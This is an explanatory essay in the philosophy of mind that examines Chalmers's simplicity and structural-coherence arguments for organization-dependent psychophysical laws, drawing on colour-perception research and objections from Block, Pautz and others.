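# Simplicity and structural coherence as arguments that psychophysical laws depend on organization

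## Psychophysical laws and what they could depend on

A psychophysical law is a law of nature that connects physical conditions with conscious experiences. It has the form "whatever meets physical condition P has experience E." "Experience" means what mental life feels like, such as the taste of a lemon or the sting of a burn, not the brain's processing of signals from the tongue or the skin. Philosophers disagree about what P involves. Some think P concerns only how the parts of a system affect one another, so a machine with the same pattern of cause and effect as a human brain would feel what the human feels. Others think the material, or some particular physical quantity in it, also matters.

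In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known defence of the view that psychophysical laws depend on organization. He argued that such laws are simpler than their rivals, and that they fit the close match between the structure of experience and the structure of the information a person can use and report. An opponent can answer that physics already contains laws about particular quantities, such as mass and charge, and that physicists do not think this makes the laws arbitrary.

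### Why posit extra laws at all

Most philosophers see no need for psychophysical laws. According to the introductory volume *Nonphysicalist Theories of Consciousness*, the majority hold that consciousness is purely physical, while a significant minority prefer dualism, idealism or panpsychism (the view that mind-like properties pervade nature). Chalmers belongs to the minority because of his view of what physical explanation can achieve.

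Gertler, in *Dualism*, gives an example of such an explanation. Lukewarm water takes the shape of its glass, and an ice cube does not. A chemist explains the difference by the make-up of the water molecules, the forces between them and the effect of temperature on those forces. These are all facts about structure and dynamics, that is, about how things are related and how they act on one another over time. Once the chemist has set them out, nothing about the difference is left to explain. Pain seems different, because someone could know every structural and dynamic fact about the neurons that fire when a person is in pain and still ask why the firing hurts.

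Chalmers uses this gap to argue about what exists. He imagines a world that matches ours particle for particle but in which nobody has any experience. Its inhabitants, called zombies, behave as we do. If this description is free of contradiction, as he thinks, then the physical facts do not entail the facts about experience, and experience is a further feature of our world. He draws the same conclusion from a physically identical world whose people have different experiences from ours. Some physicalists deny that the zombie world is coherent, and others reply that a world can be coherent to describe and still be impossible.

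Chalmers still holds that experience depends on the brain in practice. He expects that an exact physical replica of himself, built in the actual world, would share his experiences, because laws of nature, though not logic, tie experience to physical processes. He calls this position naturalistic dualism. It treats experience as a basic, non-physical feature of the world but involves no soul. Physical events still have physical causes, and the psychophysical laws add to physics without interfering with it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) states the contrast with physicalism in terms of possible worlds. A physicalist holds that no possible world has our physical facts and different mental facts. A dualist of this kind holds that such worlds are possible but have different laws of nature from ours.

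Chalmers models his approach to experience on the history of electromagnetism. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electrical and magnetic phenomena by mechanical principles and failed. James Clerk Maxwell and others then treated electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and wrote down laws for them. Physicists do not explain why there is any charge in the world, but they explain very well what charged things do. Chalmers's psychophysical laws would likewise leave the existence of experience unexplained, but they would explain why a particular system in a particular physical state has the experience it has.

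Physicalists as well as dualists can care about the content of these laws. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers separates the strength of the connection between physical conditions and experience from its shape. Dualists and physicalists disagree about its strength, that is, whether the physical condition necessitates the experience or the link is contingent, like the law of gravity. Shape concerns which physical properties appear in the condition, and so which systems have experiences. A physicalist who identifies pain with some brain process still has to decide whether the process counts as pain because of its chemistry or because of its organization. Chandaria and colleagues make much the same separation to ask which artificial systems might be conscious, and they find no consensus on what consciousness depends on.

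### Organization, substrate and awareness

"Organization" has an exact sense here. A functional organization, in Chalmers's definition, consists of a number of abstract components, a set of possible states for each component, and a system of dependencies. The dependencies fix how the state of each component follows from the earlier states of all the components and from the inputs, and how the outputs follow from the earlier states. For a system with n components that changes in discrete steps, one can write this as

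s_k(t+1) = f_k(s_1(t), …, s_n(t), input(t)) for each component k,

output(t+1) = g(s_1(t), …, s_n(t)).

The functions f_k and g carry all the content. Nothing in them mentions what the components are.

For example, suppose a system has two components, A and B, each either on or off. A is on if an input has just arrived or if B was on a moment ago, and off otherwise. B copies A's previous state. If both start off, a single input makes them take turns being on indefinitely. Two electrical relays can realize this organization, and so can two people with flags. The material or medium that realizes an organization is its substrate, so the relays and the people are different substrates for the same organization.

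To realize an organization, a system must divide into parts whose causal dependencies reliably match the specification. The parts must be such that they would have gone into the right next state from any other starting point, not just run through the right states once. This requirement answers the worry that a pail of water might realize the organization of a brain by accident. Chalmers estimates that a system of a billion components with ten states each would have to satisfy about 10^(10^9) separate conditionals of the form "given this pattern, that pattern follows."

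A brain has many organizations at once, depending on how finely one divides it. Describing it as two interacting hemispheres would omit nearly everything that produces behaviour. Chalmers therefore works with fine-grained organization, meaning organization described in enough detail to determine what the system can do. In the brain he takes this to be roughly the level of neurons, though he allows that a higher level might suffice or a lower one might be necessary. A functional duplicate of a system, which he calls a "functional isomorph", has the same fine-grained organization and is in the corresponding state at the time. The second requirement matters because a sleeping twin does not share the experiences of a twin who is awake, even if their brains have the same organization.

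The remaining term is awareness, which Chalmers uses in a technical sense for the direct availability of information for the global control of behaviour, including speech. A person who sees a red book on a table can use information about it to reach for it, comment on its colour or decide to read it. Knowing that one's bicycle is downstairs while thinking of something else does not count, because one would first have to recall the information. Awareness is defined only by the availability of information for use, so it is a matter of functional organization. Functional duplicates therefore share it by definition, whether or not they share experience. Chalmers's principle of structural coherence is the separate, substantive claim that awareness and experience also mirror each other in structure.

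### Basic and non-basic laws

A basic law is one that doesn't follow from any deeper law. The principles of thermodynamics are useful laws, but they are non-basic because they follow from deeper laws about particles. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the greatest efficiency that any heat engine could reach, given the temperatures between which it runs. About half a century later, Ludwig Boltzmann and others used the statistics of vast numbers of molecules to explain why heat behaves as it does.

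Chalmers expects a theory of consciousness to begin with high-level regularities and reach basic laws later. He hopes it will eventually provide a few basic psychophysical laws as compact as those of physics, rather than an enormous list pairing brain states with experiences one by one. The high-level regularities include structural coherence and organizational invariance, the principle that functional duplicates have experiences of exactly the same kind. Awareness is too high-level and imprecise a notion to appear in a basic law, and he grants that the coherence principle may even have exceptions. The principle still constrains proposals about the basic laws, which should have the non-basic laws as consequences, much as a theory of molecules had to account for what engineers already knew about heat.

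### Three candidate laws

Suppose a woman is looking at a ripe tomato. Let F be the fine-grained organization of her brain at that moment, and let E be her experience of red. Suppose engineers then build a functional duplicate of her brain, using a silicon chip in place of each neuron. Each chip gives the same outputs as its neuron for the same inputs. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, also affect the signalling, the engineers replace those too. When they connect the duplicate to a body and put it in front of the tomato, it remarks on the bright red. At least three laws would fit the woman's case.

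- **Law O.** Anything with organization F has experience E.
- **Law B.** F brings E only where living neurons realize it.
- **Law Q.** E depends on some physical quantity, Q, that the woman's brain carries and the duplicate lacks.

Law O is an organizational law, since its condition mentions only functional organization. Laws B and Q are substrate laws. In *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, Schaffer (2020) writes the basic laws that a naturalistic dualist needs as universal conditionals, "anything with this physical property has that mental property", and asks which physical property they should mention. O, B and Q give three different answers, though they need not be basic laws. F is an immensely complicated pattern, so O and B look like high-level regularities. Q could be anything from a basic quantity like charge to a complex feature of living tissue.

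Laws B and O both imply that living neurons with organization F have E, and nobody in this dispute denies it. They conflict because the word "only" in law B excludes every other material. A lifeless device that carried Q might have E under law Q but could not under law B.

Both substrate laws have counterparts among existing theories. Chandaria and colleagues count biological naturalism among the substrate-dependent views, along with theories that tie consciousness to electromagnetic fields or to quantum processes. A field theorist could take Q to be a certain pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field. Chips have fields too, but the definition of a functional duplicate doesn't guarantee the same pattern. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* formulates a "biological requirement" that is similar to law B but weaker. It holds that, at least as a matter of natural law,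 a conscious being must have biological states. This would allow for a conscious organism without neurons.

Under law O the duplicate has E. Under B and Q it does not, though it might have a different experience, perhaps blue where the woman has red, or none at all. The duplicate may also be impossible to build. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that organizational invariance is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons, glia and the like to realize the organization that consciousness requires. If the laws are like that, O and B would never disagree about any system that could actually exist, and their dispute would be about which feature of the brain is responsible for E.

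### Why the data do not choose

The woman knows by introspection that she has E, and nobody else observes it. In principle she could also learn everything about her own brain, and then she would know one full set of correlations between physical states and experiences. But F, living neurons and Q always occur together in her brain, so her correlations fit all three laws equally well. The same is true of every other human being.

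The three laws differ about what the duplicate experiences, but asking it what it sees would not show which law is true. Reports are behaviour, and F determines behaviour, so the duplicate says "bright red" whichever law is true. Brain scanning would not help either. As Gertler explains, a scanner can show that someone feels a tickle only because subjects' introspective reports have already been used to learn which neural activity goes with tickles.

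Much stranger hypotheses also fit the same data. Chalmers lists solipsism (only I am conscious), panpsychism, and the idea that people are conscious only in odd-numbered years. To rule these out, he appeals to simplicity, the uniformity of laws across space and time, and general plausibility. Scientists in every field rely on such criteria. Nobody accepts that the world began fifty years ago, complete with fossils and memories, though that hypothesis fits every observation. But the criteria matter more in the study of consciousness than in most sciences, where serious rival hypotheses eventually predict different measurements. O and B differ over whether the duplicate has an experience, which no instrument registers. Chalmers's argument against any extra physical condition, which he calls an X-factor, therefore rests on simplicity.

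Some of the plausibility assumptions are less neutral than others. Chalmers proposes that people's reports of their experiences are mostly accurate, which an advocate of any of the three laws can accept for human beings. He also proposes that details such as the distribution of molecules within a neuron are unlikely to affect experience unless they affect how the neuron functions. A defender of law Q has little reason to accept this, because it is close to the claim in dispute.

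Chalmers accepts that a theory built this way will always be more speculative than theories in most other sciences. He says we might be unable to choose between two equally simple theories that fit all the data and meet every plausibility constraint. But he thinks it is premature to worry about this before anyone has produced one such theory.

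## The match between the structure of experience and the structure of awareness

When a detail of someone's experience changes, so does a corresponding detail of their awareness, meaning the information they can use and report. Chalmers bases the positive part of his theory on this regularity, first as a claim about when experience occurs and then as a more specific claim about the structure of experience.

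### From co-occurrence to structure

The first claim is that experience and awareness occur together. Someone who experiences a dog's bark can mention it or go to the window, and someone whose brain makes the information "dog barking" directly available for such responses generally has an experience of barking. This holds even without a real object. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, a state with the content "dagger there" guides what he says about it. Pain has no obvious object either, but the sufferer's cognitive system still registers that something is bad, because otherwise she could not complain about it.

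The states involved in awareness are about the world or the body. A person looking at a book usually thinks about the book and only occasionally about her experience of it. These states need not be considered beliefs. Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which somebody briefly holds up seven fingers. The viewer sees all seven but has no time to count, and believes there are eight. Her belief does not match her experience, but her visual system did register seven fingers and passed the information on. On the refined definition, the contents of awareness are the contents of such registrations when they are directly available for control.

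According to the principle of structural coherence, every relation in the structure of experience has a counterpart in awareness, and vice versa. Some of these relations hold between parts of a single experience, as when a red patch appears to the left of a yellow one. Others hold between experiences a person could have at different times. For example, orange looks more like red than like blue, even to somebody who is seeing only orange.

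### The features that correspond

The geometry of the visual field is the clearest example. A person sees a large red patch with a small yellow patch close to it and some white in between. She can trace the outlines with her arm or say which patch is larger, so her visual system must make the sizes, shapes and distances available to the processes that control her movement and speech. Her brain may store some of this information as a topographic map, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points of the scene. A list of coordinates would satisfy the principle of structural coherence equally well, provided that later processes could use it.

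Objects and sounds also appear to have locations. A person who sees one cube as behind another reaches past the nearer cube to pick up the farther one. When a voice seems to come from the left, she turns left.

Chalmers proposes that the intensity of an experience corresponds to how far the underlying representation takes over the resources of later processes. The more intense a pain is, for example, the less capacity it leaves for planning dinner. Resolution corresponds more directly, since people see fine detail at the centre of the visual field and little at its edge, and the underlying representations are also finer at the centre. The edge also shows why awareness requires only that information be available. Most of what appears there never influences what a person does, though it could if she had a reason to use it.

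The match also holds for similarities and differences between experiences of the same kind, such as tastes, musical chords or colours. Chalmers credits Moritz Schlick, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, with observing that people can communicate the form of experience even if they cannot communicate its content. For example, people readily agree that red is nearer to orange than to green, though nobody can convey in words what red is like.

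### The colour space

Colour is the case that philosophers and scientists have worked out most fully. Every colour experience has a place in a space of three dimensions, which Chalmers describes as red–green, yellow–blue and white–black. He notes that the choice of axes is somewhat arbitrary but that there are always three. One can therefore write a colour as a point (r, y, w). Orange has positive values of both r and y, and pink has a positive r and a high w. In an idealized version of the space, the dissimilarity of two colours is the distance between their points:

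d(a, b) = √[(r_a − r_b)² + (y_a − y_b)² + (w_a − w_b)²].

The visual system also analyses light along three dimensions, so later processes receive three independent pieces of information about the colour of a surface. The principle of structural coherence then amounts to the existence of a correspondence f, which pairs each colour experience with a registration in the visual system so that

d(a, b) = d′(f(a), f(b)) for all colours a and b,

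where d′ measures how different the registrations are for the purposes of later processing. Exact equality is an idealization, because people's ratings of similarity are rough. A weaker version would require only that the order of similarities be the same on both sides.

This correspondence lets researchers explain the structure of experience indirectly. If later processes receive a single signal that is positive for red and negative for green, the system cannot register a surface as both reddish and greenish, because the signal cannot have both signs at once. Given structural coherence, no surface should look both reddish and greenish, and none does. Chalmers thinks researchers could use the same method to learn about the structure of a bat's experience from the discriminations it can make.

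Chalmers names Robert Van Gulick and Austen Clark among the philosophers who took this to be a complete explanation of colour experience. He replies that the explanation works only if one already assumes that the structures match. The account of visual processing does not explain why any experience accompanies the processing.

### Whether the match is trivial

Nobody needs a laboratory to predict this match. The argument has three steps:

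1. A person can report a structural feature of her experience, or act on it.
2. A system cannot report or act on a difference that it does not represent.
3. So her cognitive system represents the feature, in a form that the processes controlling behaviour can use. The feature therefore belongs to the structure of awareness.

Chalmers presents the match as predictable for this reason. People can describe the layout of their visual field, so we can conclude that the brain represents that layout somehow. Step 2 is close to a definition, so the principle may be only trivially true.

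It is not quite empty, because step 1 is a substantive claim. Experience could in principle have structure that its subject could never report, or vary while everything in her processing stayed the same. A zombie would describe a three-dimensional colour space yet have no colour experiences. Chalmers defends step 1 by assuming that people's reports of their experiences are mostly accurate, and adds that people can usually notice the experiences they have. Both generalizations have exceptions. A distracted person may take a loud noise for a pain or mislabel crimson as maroon, and some experiences may pass too quickly to notice. Chalmers thinks the generalizations hold far too often to be a coincidence, but his evidence comes from his own case, which he extends to other people on grounds of simplicity and common sense.

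The argument runs in only one direction, from experience to awareness. Whether everything in awareness also has a counterpart in experience depends partly on how one defines awareness. Chalmers added a requirement of direct access, which excludes stored knowledge, to make awareness parallel experience more closely. Refining a concept in this way is legitimate, but the match is less impressive because awareness was adjusted to fit experience.

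For these reasons, the principle is more like an assumption used to interpret experiments than a result of them. Experimenters learn about the structure of other people's experience from what those people say and do, so they cannot discover a structure in experience that is missing from awareness. They can still find where in the brain the matching structure occurs, and whether different people have the same one.

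### The colour space in the brain

An early search for the matching structure used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which records activity in thousands of small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and reconstructing color from responses in human visual cortex*, compared the patterns of activity that different colours evoked in each visual area. They used principal component analysis to find the few dimensions along which the patterns varied most. In areas V4 and VO1, the first two dimensions arranged the responses in a progression through perceptual colour space, and colours that look alike evoked the most similar patterns. They found no such arrangement in the other visual areas. These included V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, although activity in V1 gave the most accurate identification of the colour a person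 was seeing.

The result for V1 shows that a brain area can carry much information about colour without reproducing the similarities that people perceive. Accurate decoding is therefore weak evidence of a structural match. Researchers can also decode colour with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. *Temporal signatures of color are sufficient to decode color* (Battagliese, Ripsman and Conway, 2026) puts the average peak accuracy in earlier work at 51%, about 120 milliseconds after the colour appears, where guessing would give 12.5%. According to NEI Data Commons' *Decoding Color with Magnetoencephalography (MEG)*, the data set for that line of research covers 18 participants and eight colour stimuli. These figures show that the brain distinguishes the colours quickly, but not which colours it treats as alike.

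Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes an experiment in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity across the visual areas of 15 people as they looked at reds, greens and yellows. They used the recordings as benchmarks to predict which colour a person was seeing from brain activity alone. Bartels concluded that the neural reactions are fairly standard from person to person, but added that such findings cannot show how it feels to see red.

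Testing structural coherence within one person requires brain data and similarity data from that person. *From color encoding to color perception* uses MEG recordings and perceptual measurements from the same eight people, who each saw hundreds of colours, over 16,200 trials. The aim was to find out how far the geometry of each person's neural responses accounts for the ways their perception departs from the standard colour spaces.

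All such comparisons depend on a choice about what makes two brain states similar. Adam Pautz's *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream* points out that the brain states behind an experience of red and the smell of citrus are much alike, since both are patterns of firing in the same types of neurons, yet the experiences have almost nothing in common. Pautz also argues that the qualities we experience have a single privileged order of resemblance, while physical states can resemble one another in many equally good ways. He raises this as a difficulty for dualism, which has to accept that small physical differences produce enormous differences in experience. The difficulty does not refute structural coherence, because that principle compares experience with usable information, not with brain tissue. People report that colours and smells are wholly unlike, so the difference is present in awareness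 too. But a neuroscientist who finds the colour space in V4 has chosen a measure of similarity under which it appears, and part of the finding is that this measure works.

### Comparing people without assuming that red matches red

Studies that compare two people's colour similarities usually begin by pairing the first person's red with the second person's red. This assumes part of what an investigator might want to find out. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, removed the assumption. Their method resembles matching two maps of a country that have no place names, using only the distances between towns. Each group of people supplies a table D of dissimilarities between colours, and the computer looks for the pairing π of the colours in one table with the colours in the other that makes the tables agree best, by minimizing

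L(π) = Σ (D¹_ij − D²_π(i)π(j))², summed over all pairs of colours i and j.

The version used in practice allowed each colour in one table to match several in the other, with different probabilities. The labels were restored only at the end, to check whether the computer had paired red with red.

Researchers collected ratings for 93 colours online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 whose self-reported colour blindness was confirmed by a screening test. For each type of comparison, they then drew two groups of 128 people 20 times and tried to align the groups each time.

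| Groups compared | Correlation between tables (one example) | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour among the best 3 | Correct colour among the best 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The last comparison is the most informative. The correlation of 0.66 suggests that colour-blind and typical people have broadly similar colour spaces, but the alignment did little better than guessing. Kawakita and colleagues think a local difference is responsible, since greenish and reddish colours lie close together in the colour-blind group's space but far apart in the typical group's.

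These results are about groups, although the question in the paper's title is about individuals. Each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, and the researchers estimate that aligning two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. They also say the ratings may reflect concepts and other cognitive influences as well as the experiences themselves.

The vision scientists Bosten and Franklin (2025) raise a related objection in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*. Models of basic colour signals early in the visual system already account well for similarity ratings, so in their view the ratings cannot isolate processes specific to colour experience. They were responding to a study in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues compared children's and adults' colour ratings and concluded that the structures were similar, with some changes during development.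 Bosten and Franklin simulated each child by taking a random adult's ratings and adding noise, including random answers to 20% of the questions for three-year-olds and 5% for twelve-year-olds. This reproduced the apparent changes with age. When adults rate a pair such as red and blue near the bottom of the four-point scale, children's careless answers tend to raise its average rating.

The noise argument removes the evidence for developmental change but leaves the broad similarity between children and adults. The point about early signals does less damage to structural coherence than to the claim that the ratings measure experience in particular. If low-level processing explains the structure of the ratings, that is the kind of explanation Chalmers expects. But the ratings are then direct evidence about awareness, and they are evidence about experience only if we assume that the two match.

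### An inverted spectrum

Structural coherence constrains the relations among experiences, but two people could in principle have experiences with the same relations and different qualities. In a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke, a tomato looks to one person the way grass looks to another, and both call tomatoes red. In the idealized colour space above, the inversion maps (r, y, w) to (−r, y, w). Every distance stays the same, because (−r_a + r_b)² equals (r_a − r_b)². The inverted person would give the same similarity ratings as everyone else, and every relation in her experience would have its counterpart in awareness. Chalmers takes this possibility to show that an account of structure leaves out the intrinsic nature of a colour experience.

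The example works because the idealized space is symmetrical, but real colour space may not be. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026) proves that if some relabelling of the colours leaves every dissimilarity unchanged, no amount of data or computing power lets an alignment method distinguish the true pairing from the relabelled one. Nine equally spaced hues on an ideal colour circle have this symmetry, since rotating the circle by one step changes no distances. Even with sixty-four times as many attempts, the computer did almost no better at recovering the pairing on such a circle. Rotating actual observers' ratings of nine hues, by contrast, produced a mismatch of 0.26, compared with at most 0.003 on the ideal circle, and with enough attempts the computer recovered the correct pairing every time.

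Because the relations among colours are asymmetric, an inversion that only shuffles familiar colours would probably disturb some of them. If every hue in an observer's experience shifted by one step while her processing stayed the same, the similarities she experienced would no longer match the similarities in awareness. Structural coherence forbids that mismatch, so the principle rules out more than it would if colour space were perfectly symmetric. It still allows an inversion that introduces unfamiliar qualities, if they have the same asymmetric relations as ours. It also doesn't exclude a shuffle among neighbouring shades, where the mismatch would be too small to show up in similarity ratings.

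Some researchers reject the distinction between a quality and its relations. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes an approach that defines the redness of red by its place among the other colours, for instance by its being more similar to orange than to blue. Under that definition, an inversion that preserved all the relations would change nothing. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* similarly treats comparing people's experiences as a question of how similar their whole structures are, and requires the structures to align both in the features that a symmetry varies and in those it leaves fixed.

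Kawakita and colleagues more cautiously treat structural agreement as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Press coverage went further, and in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen attributes to the research the stronger hypothesis that the same overall structure means identical experiences. His objection has force against that hypothesis, and against any purely relational definition, because language models also produce human-like colour similarities, and it does not follow that they see colours.

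### Organization and substrate together

Even if the match were perfect and the structure fixed every quality of experience, all the evidence for it would come from creatures in which organization and living neurons occur together. Comparing people with typical colour vision to colour-blind people does not separate the two, because red–green colour blindness usually involves a missing or altered light-sensitive pigment in the retina. This is a material difference that also changes the causal organization of the visual processing that follows.

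Searching for the neural basis of consciousness does not help settle whether psychophysical laws depend on organization. Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 that oscillations at about 40 cycles per second in the cortex go with experience. Chalmers observes that, because no instrument detects experience directly, researchers can have evidence linking such a process to experience only if they already have evidence linking it to awareness. If the oscillations do turn out to make information globally available in human beings, a law stated in terms of oscillations would fit the human data as well as one stated in terms of availability. Chalmers regards availability as the central correlate and the oscillations as derivative, but the match between experience and awareness does not by itself justify that preference.

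If the structure of experience mirrors the structure of awareness in every possible system, then a silicon duplicate of a woman has experiences with the same structure as hers, and any law implying that it has no experience is false. Such a law could still be true if the mirroring holds only in systems made of living neurons. Human ratings and brain scans support the two versions of the principle equally, and Chalmers relies on simplicity to favour the wider one.

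Language models have neither neurons nor the organization of a human brain. Kawakita and colleagues report that such models can generate a colour structure that aligns with that of people with typical vision. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, the colour similarities of OpenAI's GPT-4 failed to align with those of colour-blind people, with a matching rate of 1.08% despite a correlation of 0.67. These results show how the models' answers are arranged, but they do not supply the missing case, because nobody knows whether the models have colour experiences for the answers to match.

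## The simplicity argument against an extra physical condition

In chapter 6 of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers defends a version of structural coherence that is not restricted to living neurons. He argues that any added condition, or X-factor, would complicate the psychophysical laws without explaining anything.

### The argument step by step

Chalmers reasons from his own case, and any reader can do the same from hers:

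1. In a person's own case, experience and awareness occur together, and their structures match in great detail. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so some law must be responsible for it.
2. Every experience she knows of comes with awareness, and she has no evidence of experience without it. The most economical assumption is that experience always requires awareness.
3. So the law, or some consequence of it, has the form "awareness plus something gives rise to experience." The "something" may turn out to be nothing.
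4. Any property could be the X-factor if she has it now and, preferably, has had it all her life. Her evidence is compatible with each of these properties.
5. No X-factor helps to explain the phenomena connected with experience. It only adds a condition to the law.
6. Among laws that fit the evidence equally well, one should accept the simplest.
7. Therefore awareness gives rise to experience with no further condition.

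Chalmers claims that cell-based biology and human neurophysiology, which people do propose as conditions for experience, are as arbitrary as conditions nobody would take seriously. Because he is Australian, his evidence fits a law on which awareness gives rise to experience only in Australians. It also fits laws that require the subject to be within a hundred million miles of a star or to be David Chalmers.

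Chalmers thinks the same of a rule against "homunculi." Such a rule would exclude the philosopher Ned Block's famous case in which the people of China simulate a brain, each playing the part of one neuron and signalling by radio. Many readers feel that this system could not have experiences. Chalmers asks them to imagine the population running a million times faster and small enough to fit inside a head. The system would then look much like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons, and he sees little reason to think that neurons would be better at producing experience.

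Awareness is also a condition, but Chalmers distinguishes it from idle ones because it might help to explain people's judgments about their own experiences, such as a woman's judgment that a tomato looks red to her. Nationality and distance from a star don't help to explain such judgments. He compares an X-factor to an exception in Newton's third law, as if every action had an equal and opposite reaction unless the objects were made of gold.

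Chalmers also thinks people believe in X-factors because they sense, correctly in his view, that experience is something over and above functional organization, but assume that everything is physical. They therefore look for a further physical ingredient, and human biology is the natural candidate. But biology does not narrow the gap between the physical facts and experience. Chalmers thinks people instead need a "Y-factor", something additional to the physical facts, which psychophysical laws provide. He says that anyone who accepts such laws does not need an X-factor as well.

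The diagnosis fits a materialist who hopes that biology will close the gap, but not a dualist who already believes in psychophysical laws and thinks they apply only to living tissue. Every psychophysical law has to mention some physical condition, so a dualist who mentions neurons is specifying the content of the one unexplained assumption already granted, not adding a second.

Chalmers calls the argument somewhat tentative because it relies so much on simplicity. He regards it as a version of the case for organizational invariance, but it needs a further step to establish invariance. Even if the silicon duplicate's experiences must have the same structure as the woman's, the material could still determine which quality fills each place in that structure. To rule this out and reach law O, Chalmers has to apply the argument again, to the claim that "organization F plus something gives rise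 to experience E," and argue that the "something" is unnecessary here too.

### Whether experience needs awareness

The argument depends more than it may seem to on the assumption that experience always requires awareness. Chalmers defends this assumption by pointing out that we have no evidence of experience without the accompanying functional processes, and that we couldn't have any, even indirectly. For example, we couldn't tell if a static electron had a rich conscious life.

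But if such evidence could not exist, we would lack it whether or not there were experiences without awareness, so its absence is not evidence against them. Chalmers acknowledges that he relies on parsimony here. He therefore uses simplicity twice, first to argue that awareness is necessary for experience and then to argue that it is sufficient.

The first use affects the second, because once we accept that awareness is necessary, every rival law has to take the form "awareness plus something" and so looks like a complication. A defender of law Q can avoid this by saying that the physical quantity Q brings experience by itself, and that awareness accompanies it in human beings because the brain processes that carry Q also make information available. Her law then has only one condition, as a law about charge does, and nothing in it resembles the exception for gold. It does imply that awareness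 plus Q brings experience, but only in the way that "arsenic is poisonous" implies "arsenic is poisonous on Tuesdays." She still has to explain why the structure of experience follows the structure of awareness so closely, but that problem is separate from the objection that her law contains an unnecessary condition.

Law B cannot avoid the complaint in this way, since it says that F brings E only where living neurons realize it. Chandaria and colleagues treat substrate theories in general as having this form. They see a requirement of living tissue as a constraint on what may realize the organization that a functional theory specifies, rather than as a further level of functional description. They add that one can treat purely organizational requirements the same way. For example, according to global workspace theory, consciousness depends on a shared store of information that many mental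 processes can use, and some versions require the store to have a limited capacity. That requirement is also an extra constraint on a simpler functional theory.

If Chalmers's reasoning counts against extra physical constraints, it should count equally against extra organizational ones. A critic might then use it against law O, since F includes the detailed organization of a whole brain, and much of that detail has nothing to do with making information available. Law O survives this criticism because it makes F sufficient for E but not necessary.

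### From neurons to other materials

Let N be the claim that every system of living neurons with organization F has experience E. Law O entails N, so O cannot be more probable than N, however simple it is. Somebody who believes N and nothing more is not proposing an X-factor, because N leaves open what happens in other materials. The real opponent of law O accepts N and adds that some non-neural system with F would lack E. These are the only two ways in which N can be true, so

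P(N) = P(O) + P(N, and some non-neural duplicate lacks E).

Everyone in this dispute accepts N, so the simplicity argument has to show that the first term on the right is larger than the second.

The comparison with gold makes the argument look easier than it is, because anyone could refute an exception for gold by pushing against a gold bar. A closer parallel would be an exception for a material that nobody has tested. Physicists would reasonably reject that too, because the third law has held for every material they have tested, whereas researchers have confirmed experience in only one kind of material.

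Scientists in a community where every object is made of iron would find that a magnet attracts everything they hold near it. The law "magnets attract everything" would fit all their observations and be simpler than "magnets attract everything made of iron." The mention of iron would seem unnecessary to them, because it would not help explain anything they had seen. But the simpler law is false, and they would discover this if they tested a piece of copper.

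Some possible X-factors vary within a single life. A person goes on having experiences as she moves between cities, as she ages and as her body replaces the molecules in her neurons, so she has some evidence that her location and her particular molecules do not matter. But she has never had an experience with a brain made of anything but neurons, and neither has anyone else she could ask.

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) develops this limitation into a general problem. Any science of consciousness has to start from human beings and creatures with similar nervous systems, and he asks how it could generalize to creatures that are physically different. His example is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. Data shares with human beings all the causal relations among mental states, inputs and outputs that common sense recognizes, but his physical mechanisms are fundamentally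 different. This is a looser match than functional duplication in Chalmers's sense.

Block thinks that the android's functional similarity to us is a reason to believe it is conscious, and that its different construction is a reason to doubt it. He thinks neither reason is strong enough to justify a belief, and that we currently have no conception of what evidence would be strong enough.

How bright a light seems to people is proportional to its energy raised to a fixed power, and similar rules with other exponents hold for the other senses. Suppose the android's reports do not follow such a rule. To know whether this matters, scientists would have to know whether the rule is a law of consciousness or only a law of the human mechanisms that realize it. Block argues that they cannot find this out without first knowing whether the android is conscious.

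A functional duplicate in Chalmers's sense would give the same reports as the woman, so it would obey the same rule. It would still differ from her in other ways, just as two computers that run the same computation on different hardware can react differently to humidity or magnetic fields. According to the X-factor argument, every such difference is due to the mechanism and none to consciousness. That may be correct, but the argument's only support for it is simplicity.

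Scientists do not always prefer the wider law. In another of Block's examples, water freezes when its molecules form a lattice, while molten glass hardens without forming one. Scientists recognize two processes here, rather than a single process of solidification, because the underlying mechanisms are so different. Block does not think that one can divide consciousness in the same way. "Hardening" may be only a convenient label for two processes, but if the android feels anything at all, then it really does have something in common with a human being, which gives some support to a law that covers both.

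Block reports an objection from Brian McLaughlin, who thinks that people already give more weight to physical make-up than to function when they judge whether others are conscious. A human baby and a paralysed person with Alzheimer's disease do very little that a typical adult does, yet people are confident that both have sensations because their bodies are like ours. They would be less confident about a robot that behaved exactly like the baby. On McLaughlin's view, similar behaviour matters mainly as evidence of a similar physical make-up, so it loses its force when we discover that the make-up is different.

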